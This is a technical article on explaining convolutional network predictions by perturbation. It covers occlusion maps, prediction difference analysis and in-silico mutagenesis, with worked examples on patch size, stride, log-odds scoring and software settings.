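# Explaining convolutional network predictions by occlusion, patch marginalisation and in-silico mutagenesis, and what it costs

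## What a perturbation map measures

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that researchers use mainly to classify images and, more recently, to predict biological properties of DNA from its sequence. It has millions of parameters, and inspecting them does not reveal why it classified a particular photograph as an ostrich. In a perturbation method, an experimenter deliberately changes part of the input, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this across the whole input produces an attribution map, an array of scores for the effect of each pixel, block of pixels or DNA letter on one output.

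Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, group three perturbation methods together. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced each small patch of an image with several plausible alternatives and averaged the predictions, a method called prediction difference analysis. In-silico mutagenesis, the counterpart in genetics, changes a DNA sequence one letter at a time and records the predicted effect of each change.

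### From an image or a sequence to class scores

A trained classification network is a fixed function f that takes a grid of numbers and returns a list of numbers, one for each class. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, the input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes, and the output covers 1,000 object classes.

The function consists of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer places each filter over a window of the input, multiplies each value by the weight over it and adds up the products. It repeats this with the same weights at every window, so a filter responds to its pattern anywhere in the image. Zeiler and Fergus's first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time. The results for one filter form a feature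 map, and each number in the map is the activation of one unit. A rectifier then sets negative activations to zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, again moving two positions at a time. This leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 units.

Each of those pooled units depends only on an 11 by 11 pixel square of the photograph, called its receptive field, because three neighbouring filter positions, two pixels apart, together span 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 pixels. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer, and the last layers connect every unit to every unit in the layer below, so any pixel can affect any class score.

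The final layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logit for class c is written z_c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. One run of this computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

Networks for DNA differ from those for images mainly in their input and output. The input is a grid with four rows, for the letters A, C, G and T, and one column for each position in the sequence. Each column has a 1 in the row of the letter at that position and zeros elsewhere. The network in *CROTON*, which predicts the outcomes of gene editing, takes a 4-by-60 grid. Filters in the first layer respond to motifs, short recurring patterns of letters, many of which match known binding sites of proteins, according to the review *Deep learning approaches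 for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction*. A single network often has many outputs, each with its own attribution map. DeepSEA, an early model that *DeepGeSeq* describes and retrains, predicts 919 chromatin profiles, which are measurements of protein binding, chemical marks and openness along the genome.

### The shared recipe

Let x be the input, S the part to be altered and f the one output of interest. The score of S is

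f(x) − f(x with S replaced).

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "dog", and 0.60 once a grey patch hides the dog's face. The face scores 0.35, the drop in probability. A positive score means that removing the region reduced support for the class, and a negative score means that removing it increased support. Zintgraf and colleagues found both in a picture of a cockatoo, where the bird's facial features counted for "cockatoo" and parts of its body counted against. They attribute the negative scores to the white body, which was probably evidence for the runner-up class, white wolf. Some DNA studies reverse the subtraction. PlantDeepSEA, a web service that predicts the regulatory effects of variants, subtracts the original prediction from the mutated one, so a letter that supports the output has a negative score in its heat maps.

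Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published explanation methods share the same structure. On their account, three choices define a method: how to remove a feature, which output or other behaviour of the model to monitor, and how to condense the results into one score per feature. Prediction difference analysis and Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion differ only in how they remove features. Covert and colleagues trace the underlying logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in all but one respect.

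A perturbation experiment compares a network's outputs on two inputs, the original and an altered copy, and the difference between those outputs is exact. Interpreting that difference as "the importance of the face" requires an argument. Covering the face in a photograph with a grey patch removes the face but also adds the patch, and if the altered photograph resembles nothing in the training data (an off-distribution input), the output may have changed because of the patch. The score therefore depends on both the altered region S and its replacement, and it describes the network without identifying what causes the label in the world.

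### A finite change and a gradient

The main alternative to perturbation is the gradient. The derivative of a class score with respect to one pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel's value changes by a vanishingly small amount, and the gradient collects these rates for all pixels. Training already uses a backward pass, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from output to input, to find how the error depends on every weight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, held the weights fixed and continued the calculation down to the pixels. This gives a map of the whole image from a single backward pass, whereas a perturbation map needs a forward pass for each alteration.

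The gradient gives a linear approximation of the network around the original image x. For a nearby image x′, f(x′) ≈ f(x) + w · (x′ − x), where w is the gradient at x. Replacing a patch is usually not a small change, and gradient and perturbation maps can disagree for two reasons.

Perturbation scores and gradients can differ even when the network is linear. If a pixel with weight w_i changes from x_i to r_i, the score falls by w_i(x_i − r_i). If two pixels both have a weight of 0.02 but have brightnesses of 200 and 10, setting each to 0 gives perturbation scores of 4 and 0.2, while the gradient is 0.02 at both. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large gradient as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most. This measures sensitivity without accounting for how much the pixel's present value contributes. Their maps also drop the gradient's sign because they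 keep the largest absolute value across the colour channels.

The other reason is curvature. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with one rectified unit whose output is x − 10 when x exceeds 10 and zero otherwise. At x = 12 the gradient is 1, and extending that slope down to x = 0 predicts a fall of 12. The actual fall is 2, since the output cannot go below zero. At x = 8 the gradient is zero, yet raising x to 20 increases the output by 10. A finite change measures the net effect of moving between two inputs, which the slope at one of them can miss.

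The gradient has the advantage of coming from the unaltered image, so it raises no question about grey patches. But it requires access to the network's internals and a differentiable function. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) classes occlusion among the "input modification" methods, which treat the network as a black box. Anyone who can submit inputs and read outputs can make a perturbation map, and the model need not be a neural network. Zintgraf and colleagues also applied their method to a logistic regression on brain scans.

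### Probability, logit or log-odds

The recipe does not specify which number to use for f. Probability is the easiest to explain to a user, but it compresses changes near 0 and 1. The log-odds, the base-2 logarithm of p/(1 − p), avoids this compression. It is measured in bits, and a fall of one bit means that the odds have halved. The weight of evidence, which Zintgraf and colleagues report, is the log-odds for the full input minus the log-odds with the feature removed.

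| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.33 |

A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts the odds from 999 to 1 to 99 to 1, roughly a factor of ten. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts them by a factor of only 1.5. The second change is eleven times larger than the first on a probability map, but nearly six times smaller on a log-odds map. When the network is almost certain of its classification, a probability map can therefore look almost blank even where covering a region cuts the odds tenfold. A log-odds map can instead highlight changes that may not matter, since a drop from 0.01 to 0.001 scores 3.33 bits, the same as the fall from 0.999 to 0.99. Log-odds are also infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so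 Zintgraf and colleagues adjust their probabilities slightly before taking the logarithm.

The logit differs from both in a more basic way, because it concerns one class alone. Under a softmax, the natural logarithm of the odds of class c equals z_c minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_j) over all the other classes, so the odds also depend on the competing classes. Suppose the logits for "dog", "ball" and "chair" are 5, 2 and 1, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.94. A perturbation that only raises "ball" to 5 reduces the probability of "dog" to 0.50 and its log-odds by 3.9 bits, but does not change its logit. Conversely, a perturbation that lowers all three logits by 2 appears as a drop of 2 in the logit map but does not change the probabilities.

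When Simonyan and colleagues generated artificial images to maximise a class, they optimised the logit because an image can also raise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes. The images they obtained by optimising the probability were visually poor. Zintgraf and colleagues mapped the same photographs using both the logits and the softmax outputs. For an elephant, the network's top three classes were three kinds of elephant. Their logit maps looked alike, since much the same features identify all three. The maps made after the softmax differed, and showed that the ears distinguished the winning kind from its rivals. The logit is therefore suited to showing what in the picture supports "elephant", while the log-odds or the probability is suited to showing why the network favoured this kind of elephant over another.

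Networks for DNA often avoid the complication because each output answers its own yes-or-no question. A logistic function then converts each logit to a probability without reference to the other outputs, so the logit is the log-odds, in natural units instead of bits. This is also why "logit" has two meanings in the literature. *PlantDeepSEA* reports the differences in probability and in log-odds for every mutation, and stores the log-odds differences in a file labelled "logits".

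### Making a feature unknown

Replacing S is a substitute for finding out what the network would predict without any information about S, which is harder. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) set out three ways to obtain such a prediction, and Zintgraf and colleagues extended their method from general classifiers to images.

The most direct way to remove a feature is to mark it as unknown. Some classifiers allow this. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, can omit the missing feature from its product of probabilities. A convolutional layer multiplies every input by a weight, and no input value means "no information", since even zero represents a colour. However, Covert and colleagues point out that a network trained with some features blanked out can learn to treat the blank as a missing value. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network partly on images with random regions set to zero,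 but an experimenter explaining an existing network cannot assume it was trained this way.

Another way is to retrain the classifier without the feature and compare the two predictions. Zeiler and Fergus needed about 12 days on one graphics card to train their network. Retraining it once for each of the 50,176 pixel positions left out would have taken about 1,650 years on that card, and more than five years even at an hour per run. A retrained network also has different weights and may have learned to use other features in place of the missing one, so its prediction shows how much information the data contain without that feature, not what the original network did with it.

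The remaining option is to simulate the feature's absence. The experimenter replaces S with many different values, runs the network on each version, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to likelier values. This is the practical choice for a large network because it requires only forward passes and leaves the network unchanged. The difficulty is then deciding which values are likely, given the rest of the image. Zeiler and Fergus's grey square avoids that decision by using one fixed colour instead of a range of values, so it needs only one forward pass per position.

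## Making an occlusion map of an image

To make an occlusion map, an experimenter first chooses an output to track, usually the probability or logit of one class, and runs the network on the unaltered image to get a starting value. The experimenter then sets the width k of a square patch and the stride s by which it moves, both in pixels, as well as the patch's colour, which Grün and colleagues found affects the map. The patch starts in the top left corner, moves along the row in steps of s pixels, then drops s pixels and begins the next row. At each position, the experimenter covers only that square on a fresh copy of the image, runs the network and records the output.

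### From patch positions to pixel scores

This loop gives one number for each patch position. When the stride is smaller than the patch, most pixels lie under several patches, so making a map of the image requires a rule for setting each pixel's value. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), which used a 5-by-5 window and a stride of 1, gives each pixel the average drop over all the patches that contain it.

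A 4-by-4 image is enough to see what averaging does. Suppose that only the pixel in row 2, column 2 matters, and that covering it lowers the probability of the class from 0.9 to 0.5, whatever else the patch covers. A 2-by-2 patch with a stride of 1 has three positions across and three down. Four of the nine positions cover the important pixel and record a drop of 0.4, and the other five record zero. Averaging gives these pixel scores:

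| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pixel in row 3, column 3 lies under four patches, only one of which covers the important pixel, so it scores 0.4/4 = 0.1. The top left pixel lies under a single patch, which also covers the important pixel, so it scores 0.4. The map therefore shows the important pixel as a blob three pixels wide, and three of the four pixels with the highest score have no effect on the network. In a larger image, away from the edges, the average does peak at the important pixel, but the blob is 2k − 1 pixels wide. With a stride of 2, four patches cover the example image without overlapping, and the top left quarter of the map scores 0.4 while the rest scores zero.

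*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses a different rule. It divides each drop by the original probability, sums the results over all patches covering a pixel, and scales the map so that its scores total 1. In the example, the important pixel then scores 0.25, the pixels beside, above and below it score 0.125, and its diagonal neighbours score 0.0625, so the map peaks in the right place. But summing gives higher scores to pixels covered by more patches. If every patch produced the same drop, the four central pixels would score four times as much as the corners.

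A third option is to store each difference only at the centre of the patch. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which compares its gradient-based method with occlusion, does this after padding the image with zeros, so that the map is the same size as the original image.

Colour schemes also differ. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability that remained after covering each region, so the important regions in their maps are the low, blue ones. *Grad-CAM* also uses blue where covering a region lowered the score, and uses red where it raised the score, which may indicate an object of another class. A map of the drop in probability has its highest values where these maps are blue. Some later processing removes the distinction between evidence for and against the class. For example, *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* shifted all scores to be non-negative before measuring how spread out its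 maps were, so zero no longer meant "no effect".

### The experiment of Zeiler and Fergus

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. Reliance on the surroundings was plausible, because they found a feature map in layer 5, the last convolutional layer of their network, that responded to grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it.

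They slid a grey square over three test photographs and took three readings at each position. The first was the summed activity of one layer-5 feature map. Layer 5 has 256 maps, and they used the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The second was the probability the network gave the correct class, and the third was the label it rated most probable.

The first photograph shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The strongest feature map responded to the dog's face, and covering the face reduced both the activity of that map and the probability of "Pomeranian". The top label remained "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible.

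In the second photograph, whose correct label is "car wheel", the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" depended most on the wheel. Elsewhere in the label map, the top label became "racer", "cab" or "police van".

The third photograph contains people and an Afghan hound. Its strongest feature map responded to the faces, but the probability of "Afghan hound" fell when the square covered the dog. The figure in the version that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014 shows ten different labels coming top as the square moved, including two kinds of setter, "fur coat", "academic gown" and "ice lolly". The probability map alone would not have revealed the confusion with "ice lolly". *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) treats that confusion as a sign that the network's behaviour on this image needs further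 investigation.

The feature map and the class probability can be most sensitive to different parts of the image because the class score depends on all 256 maps, with different weights for different classes. Suppose a map for faces has a total activity of 100 and a weight of 0.01 in the logit for "Afghan hound", while a map for long-haired dogs has an activity of 40 and a weight of 0.1. Covering the faces lowers the logit by 1 and covering the dog lowers it by 4, even though the face map is more active. The real network has fully connected layers between the maps and the logits, so the effect of one map also depends on the others, but a map's strength of response and its importance for a class are still separate quantities.

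Zeiler and Fergus used the feature-map reading to check their method of projecting a unit's activation back to the pixels, which was meant to show what had caused the activation. Activity in the map fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, and they took this as confirmation that the projections were accurate.

They concluded that the network localises objects and does not rely only on the broad scene. The evidence is good for these three photographs, since the probability of the correct class fell when the square hid the object. But they don't report how often this happened in a larger set of images, and a network can use the object and its surroundings together. Neither the 2013 version nor the published one gives the square's size or stride, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

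### Masking the same part of five dogs

The 2013 version contains a second occlusion experiment, which the published version leaves out. Zeiler and Fergus asked whether the network represents the left eye similarly in different dogs, although nothing in its design specifies which parts correspond. They used five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each, either the right eye, the left eye or the nose. For comparison, they masked random parts of the dogs.

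For image i and layer l, they recorded the list of activations before masking, x_i, and after masking, x̃_i, and took the difference ε_i = x_i − x̃_i. They kept only the sign of each entry, which tells whether masking lowered or raised that unit's activation. They then compared every pair of dogs by the Hamming distance, the number of entries at which two lists differ. If hiding the left eye lowers one unit and raises another in both dogs, the lists agree at those two entries. A low value therefore means that masking the part changes the representation in a consistent way. These are their averages, which they label "mean feature sign change", with the spread they report:

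| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, masking an eye changed the activations much more consistently than masking a random part. The result for the nose was weaker, because its range overlapped with the range for random parts. At layer 7, the last layer before the class scores, the difference nearly disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be separating the breeds, a task for which a shared representation of "eye" is less useful.

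Five dogs make only ten pairs, and the position of the masks may explain part of the gap at layer 5. Units in that layer still correspond to places in the image, and the left eyes of dogs facing the camera are probably in similar places from one photograph to the next, while random masks may not be.

### Patch size and stride

Patch size can determine what a map appears to show. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested this with two images of a tennis ball on a black background, each 224 by 224 pixels. The ball was 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in the other. They made maps of both with patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels.

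For the large ball, the maps were blank at the three smallest sizes. A 29-pixel patch covers at most 15 per cent of an 84-pixel ball, and the classifier could still identify the ball from the rest. A reader who did not know the patch size might conclude that the ball had no influence on the label "tennis ball". For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball. At a stride of 1, a 53-pixel patch touches a 19-pixel ball at 19 + 53 − 1 = 71 successive positions along a row, so the map can show a region 71 pixels wide.

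Bansal and colleagues then used 1,735 photographs and four classifiers, keeping the stride at 3, and compared the maps for a 29-pixel patch with those for the other four sizes. Changing the patch size altered the occlusion maps more than changing the settings of two other methods altered theirs. Two of the classifiers had been trained to resist small changes in pixel values, but their occlusion maps were not significantly more stable. Changing the patch from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps looking almost identical, but for the two ordinary classifiers the score for how well a map located the object still varied by about 10 per cent of its average.

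The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the experimenter may not know in advance. *Grad-CAM* compared masks of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels and judged 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness, but only by eye and on one photograph containing a cat. It is safer to make maps at several sizes and see which features persist, or to start with large patches and use smaller ones only where the output changed. A region that appears only with large patches may contain evidence that a small patch cannot fully hide.

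The patch width k determines how far a small feature spreads on the map, while the stride s determines how finely the patch samples the image. If the patches do not overlap, the result depends on where the grid falls, because the border between two patches can cut an eye in half, so that neither patch hides all of it. Ignoring the edges of the image, a feature w pixels wide is certain to lie completely inside some patch only if w is at most k − s + 1. Without overlap, s equals k, so only features one pixel wide are certain to fit.

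Recent medical studies differ widely in patch size and stride. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* used a 28-pixel grey patch and a stride of 14 on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, to balance computing time against resolution. With those settings, at least one patch fully covers any feature up to 15 pixels wide. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applied the method to recordings of brain activity, using windows of 50 time points and a stride of 25, so at least one window covers any feature up to 26 points long. It explains that, as with images, large windows obscure where the relevant signal is, while small ones may not disturb a pattern that extends over time. *Predicting 2-year time to progression in diffuse large B cell lymphoma* divided whole-body scans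 into non-overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 by 5 voxels, the three-dimensional counterparts of pixels. This takes less computation than overlapping blocks, but a tumour can straddle several blocks, and then no single perturbation removes it.

### Superpixels and anatomical regions

A square patch does not follow the outlines of the things it covers. Covering a superpixel instead, a group of adjoining pixels with similar colours, makes the altered regions follow edges in the image. This avoids the square blobs that a sliding patch produces around small objects, but the user must still choose the size of the regions by setting the number of superpixels. Bansal and colleagues examined LIME, a method that hides random sets of superpixels and scores each superpixel from the resulting outputs. On one measure of accuracy, changing the number of superpixels caused about 130 times as much variation as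 changing the random seed.

In brain scans, an anatomical atlas can supply the regions to cover. Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, compared four kinds of map for a network that distinguished patients from healthy controls with 77 per cent accuracy. They made one by covering part of each scan with a cube 40 voxels (40 millimetres) on each side, another by covering one whole atlas region at a time, and two more from gradients. To compare the maps, they added up the scores in each brain region and divided by the total for the brain.

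| Share of total score, Alzheimer's patients | Gradient | Guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) | Sliding cube | Atlas regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle temporal gyrus | 6.1% | 7.0% | 12.1% | 29.7% |
| Inferior temporal gyrus | 5.9% | 5.7% | 9.2% | 14.8% |

All four methods ranked these two parts of the temporal lobe highest, and the medical literature links the temporal lobe to Alzheimer's disease. But covering atlas regions gave the middle temporal gyrus almost five times the share that the gradient gave it. Rieke and colleagues attribute this to covering only one region at a time. When evidence extends over many regions, as it may in the cortex, covering any one of them leaves the rest visible, so each gets a score close to zero. Covering a cube has the same limitation. *Understanding 3D CNN Behavior for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis from Brain PET Scan* (2019) found a similar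 pattern with another type of scan. The patch could not completely cover areas such as the cortex, and covering atlas regions gave the temporal lobe very high scores.

Rieke and colleagues therefore recommend gradient methods where the evidence is likely to be spread out. This is reasonable advice, but they had no independent record of what their network used, so their comparison cannot establish which map was most accurate. Scores for atlas regions refer to structures a doctor can name, but the regions differ in size, and a large one can score highly partly because covering it removes more of the brain. Using a larger patch does not always help when evidence is spread out. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), a review, describes an Alzheimer's study whose occlusion map could not be meaningfully interpreted because the patch was too large.

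### Settings in software

Captum, a library of explanation methods for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, runs the whole loop and averages the differences where patches overlap. The user controls it through these settings:

| Setting | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `forward_func` | Function whose output Captum records | None; the user supplies it |
| `target` | Which output to follow, such as the index of a class | None; needed if there are several outputs |
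| `sliding_window_shapes` | Size of the patch in each dimension | None; the user supplies it |
| `strides` | Step in each dimension | 1 |
| `baselines` | Value that replaces the covered part | 0 |
| `perturbations_per_eval` | Altered copies of each image to process in one batch | 1 |

PyTorch image classifiers usually return logits, so a user who wants a map of probabilities has to pass a function that applies the softmax to the model's output. The patch has a depth as well as a height and width. For a colour image, a 3 by 45 by 45 patch covers all three colour planes at once, whereas a 1 by 45 by 45 patch covers one plane at a time and measures the effect of hiding only that plane.

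The colour of the default replacement value, 0, depends on how the user prepared the image. PyTorch's worked example, *Model Interpretability using Captum*, first subtracts the average colour of the training images, so 0 appears as grey. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1 without that step, 0 produces a black square.

The example uses "Labrador" as the target class, with a window of 3 by 45 by 45 and a stride of 9 pixels. It says the window should be large enough to change the object's appearance. Along a side of n pixels, Captum places a patch of width k with stride s at (n − k)/s + 1 positions, rounding the fraction up. For an image 224 pixels wide, the fraction is 179/9, which rounds up to 20, so there are 21 positions in each direction. The last patch starts 180 pixels from the left or top edge and would end one pixel outside the image, so Captum cuts it to 44 pixels. Captum's documentation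 warns of this effect, which is negligible here. With a large stride, however, the last patch can be much narrower than the others, and the scores along the right and bottom edges are then not comparable with the rest.

Captum rejects a stride larger than the patch, which would leave strips of the image untested. The *SlidingWindow* tool in another library, xaitk-saliency, produces only the masks. It allows such strides, but its documentation warns that they leave gaps, and that coverage is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the patch size exactly. This unevenness occurs with the tool's default window of 50 pixels and stride of 20. Along each axis, a pixel away from the edges lies under two or three window positions, so it lies under four, six or nine masks in all. Averaging corrects for that difference, but a map that simply adds up the drops would have a grid pattern caused by the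 settings rather than the network.

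## Averaging over plausible patches: prediction difference analysis

Prediction difference analysis averages the network's predictions over several plausible replacement patches, instead of covering the region with a fixed colour as an occlusion map does. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's original version removed one feature at a time and ignored how features depend on each other. For images, Zintgraf and colleagues removed whole patches and drew replacements that fit the surrounding pixels. They also extended the method to units inside the network.

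### The average and its approximation

Let x_i be the feature to remove and x∖i the rest of the input. The goal is p(c | x∖i), the probability of class c when x_i is unknown. By the rules of probability, this is

p(c | x∖i) = Σ p(x_i | x∖i) · p(c | x∖i, x_i),

where the sum runs over every value that x_i could take. The second factor is the network's output with that value in place, which takes one forward pass. The first factor is a weight, the probability of that value given the rest of the input. Statisticians call this calculation marginalising the feature.

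The weights are hard to estimate because they require a model of how each feature depends on all the others. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko avoided the need for this model by treating each feature as independent of the rest, which replaces p(x_i | x∖i) with p(x_i). They could then estimate the weights by counting how often each value occurs in the data.

This approximation is poor for images. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* that a red pixel is unlikely to appear in a clear blue sky. Suppose a pixel can only be blue or red, and the network gives "kite" a probability of 0.3 if it is blue and 0.9 if it is red. If a fifth of all pixels in the data are red, the approximation gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. But if the surrounding sky makes red only 1 per cent likely, the correct average is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.306. The pixel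 is blue, so the network's actual output is 0.3, and the approximation makes an almost irrelevant pixel look like evidence against "kite".

The full sum is impossible to compute when a whole patch is removed. A colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels contains 300 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^722 possible patches. The experimenter therefore draws a small sample of patches and averages the outputs. The average needs no weights because more likely patches are drawn more often.

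### Drawing a patch that fits its surroundings

Zintgraf and colleagues based their sampling on two properties of photographs. A pixel depends mostly on the pixels close to it, so they could ignore everything outside a larger patch, l pixels wide, that contains the patch to be replaced. This dependence is also much the same everywhere in the image, so they could fit one model to patches from many places and use it at every position. Their usual settings were k = 10 and l = 14, which leaves a frame two pixels wide, or 96 pixels, around the 100 pixels to be replaced.

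They modelled the larger patch with a multivariate normal distribution, which has a mean for each pixel and a covariance for each pair of pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues estimated these from about 25,000 patches in the 2016 version of their work. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the means of the inner patch and the frame, and let Σ₁₁, Σ₁₂, Σ₂₁ and Σ₂₂ be the corresponding blocks of the covariance matrix. If the frame has the values x₂, the inner patch follows a normal distribution with

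mean = μ₁ + Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ (x₂ − μ₂)

covariance = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ Σ₂₁.

Suppose we sample one inner pixel based on one neighbour. Both have a mean brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 50, and their correlation is 0.95. If the neighbour's brightness is 200, the inner pixel's conditional mean is 120 + 0.95 × 80 = 196, and its conditional standard deviation is 50 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 16. Conditional sampling therefore draws values close to 196, whereas marginal sampling, which ignores the neighbour, draws values spread widely around 120.

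The equations leave some choices open, and *DeepVis PredDiff*, the code that Zintgraf and colleagues released, settles them as follows:

- It fits a separate normal distribution to each colour channel. The red, green and blue values of a replacement therefore vary independently of each other, which can produce colours that do not occur in the surroundings.
- A normal distribution has no limits, so the code cuts off sampled values at the lowest and highest values in its data.
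- Near the edge of the image there is no room for a frame on every side, so the code shifts the larger patch inwards.
- It fits the distribution to the images in its data folder. The folder comes with only three photographs, so a user should add many more first.

A normal distribution can continue a shade or a gradual change of brightness from the frame into the patch, but it cannot produce a plausible eye. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) also objects that the frame is too local, since similar patches can mean different things in different scenes. Zintgraf and colleagues expected a more sophisticated generative model to improve the maps by giving predictable pixels even lower scores, but to require much more computation. Lower scores would improve the maps only if predictable pixels should score low, which is open to dispute.

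### The algorithm

The procedure needs the network, the image, the class c, the sizes k and l, the fitted distribution and the number of samples S. It runs as follows:

1. Create two arrays the size of the image and fill them with zeros. One, WE, will hold the total weight of evidence for each pixel, and the other, counts, the number of patches that have covered it.
2. Choose a k-by-k patch, make a fresh copy of the image and set a running sum to zero.
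3. Find the l-by-l patch that contains it.
4. Draw a replacement for the inner patch, given the frame, and put it in the copy. Run the network and add the probability of class c to the running sum. Repeat this step until there are S samples.
5. Divide the sum by S. The result is the estimate of p(c | x without the patch).
6. Subtract the log-odds of this estimate from the log-odds for the original image. Add the difference to WE at every pixel in the patch, and add 1 to counts at the same pixels.
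7. Repeat from step 2 for every possible position of the patch, moving one pixel at a time.
8. Divide WE by counts, pixel by pixel, to get the map.

The last step is the same averaging that occlusion maps often use for overlapping patches. The replacement covers all three colour channels at once. Each forward pass gives a probability for every class, so the same run can produce a map for every class, and *DeepVis PredDiff* stores them all.

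### Scoring one patch

Suppose the network gives the original photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog". Ten replacements for one patch give these probabilities:

0.85, 0.40, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35, 0.80, 0.65, 0.45, 0.75, 0.50

The mean of the ten probabilities is 0.60. The odds for the original photograph are 0.90/0.10 = 9, and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. With the patch unknown, the odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits. The weight of evidence is the difference, log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, so knowing the patch multiplies the odds of "dog" by six. The equation averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the ten log-odds instead would give a score of 2.50 bits.

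*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) describes two other ways to compare the predictions. The difference in probability, which Gu and Tresp use, gives this patch a score of 0.30. The difference in log probability is log₂(0.90/0.60) = 0.58 bits. It cannot exceed −log₂ 0.60 = 0.74 bits here, even if the network is certain of the dog, whereas the log-odds have no such limit.

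Weight of evidence also has a meaning outside machine learning. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, take it from information theory as the basis for an explanation method of their own. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log-odds of c after learning x_i is

log₂ [ p(x_i | c, x∖i) / p(x_i | not c, x∖i) ].

A score of 2.58 bits would therefore mean that, given the rest of the photograph, this patch is six times as likely in a picture of a dog as in any other picture. This reading of the score as a likelihood ratio is exact only if the network's probabilities are accurate and the replacements come from the true distribution. Otherwise it is approximate, though the score still measures how the network's output changes.

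### The Laplace correction

To keep the log-odds finite, Zintgraf and colleagues first replace each probability p with

(pN + 1)/(N + K),

where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary example of each class to the data. *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, a software manual, describes the effect as pushing probabilities away from 0 and 1 and towards a uniform distribution. The larger N is, the smaller the effect.

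With a million training images and 1,000 classes, the correction reduces the score in the example from 2.58 to 2.57 bits. Its effect is much larger when the network is nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 scores 3.32 bits without the correction but only 0.86 with it, because the 999 imaginary examples of other classes limit the log-odds to about 10 bits even at a probability of 1. Two maps of a very confident prediction can therefore differ in the strength of their scores if they use different values of N, even with the same network and samples.

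### How many samples are enough

The ten probabilities in the example have a standard deviation of 0.175, so the standard error of their mean is 0.175/√10 = 0.055. The score would be 2.25 bits if the true mean were one standard error higher and 2.91 bits if it were one standard error lower. Halving the standard error would take 40 samples.

The same error in the probability changes the log-odds more near 0 or 1. An error of 0.01 changes them by 0.06 bits around a mean of 0.60 and by about 0.7 bits around 0.98.

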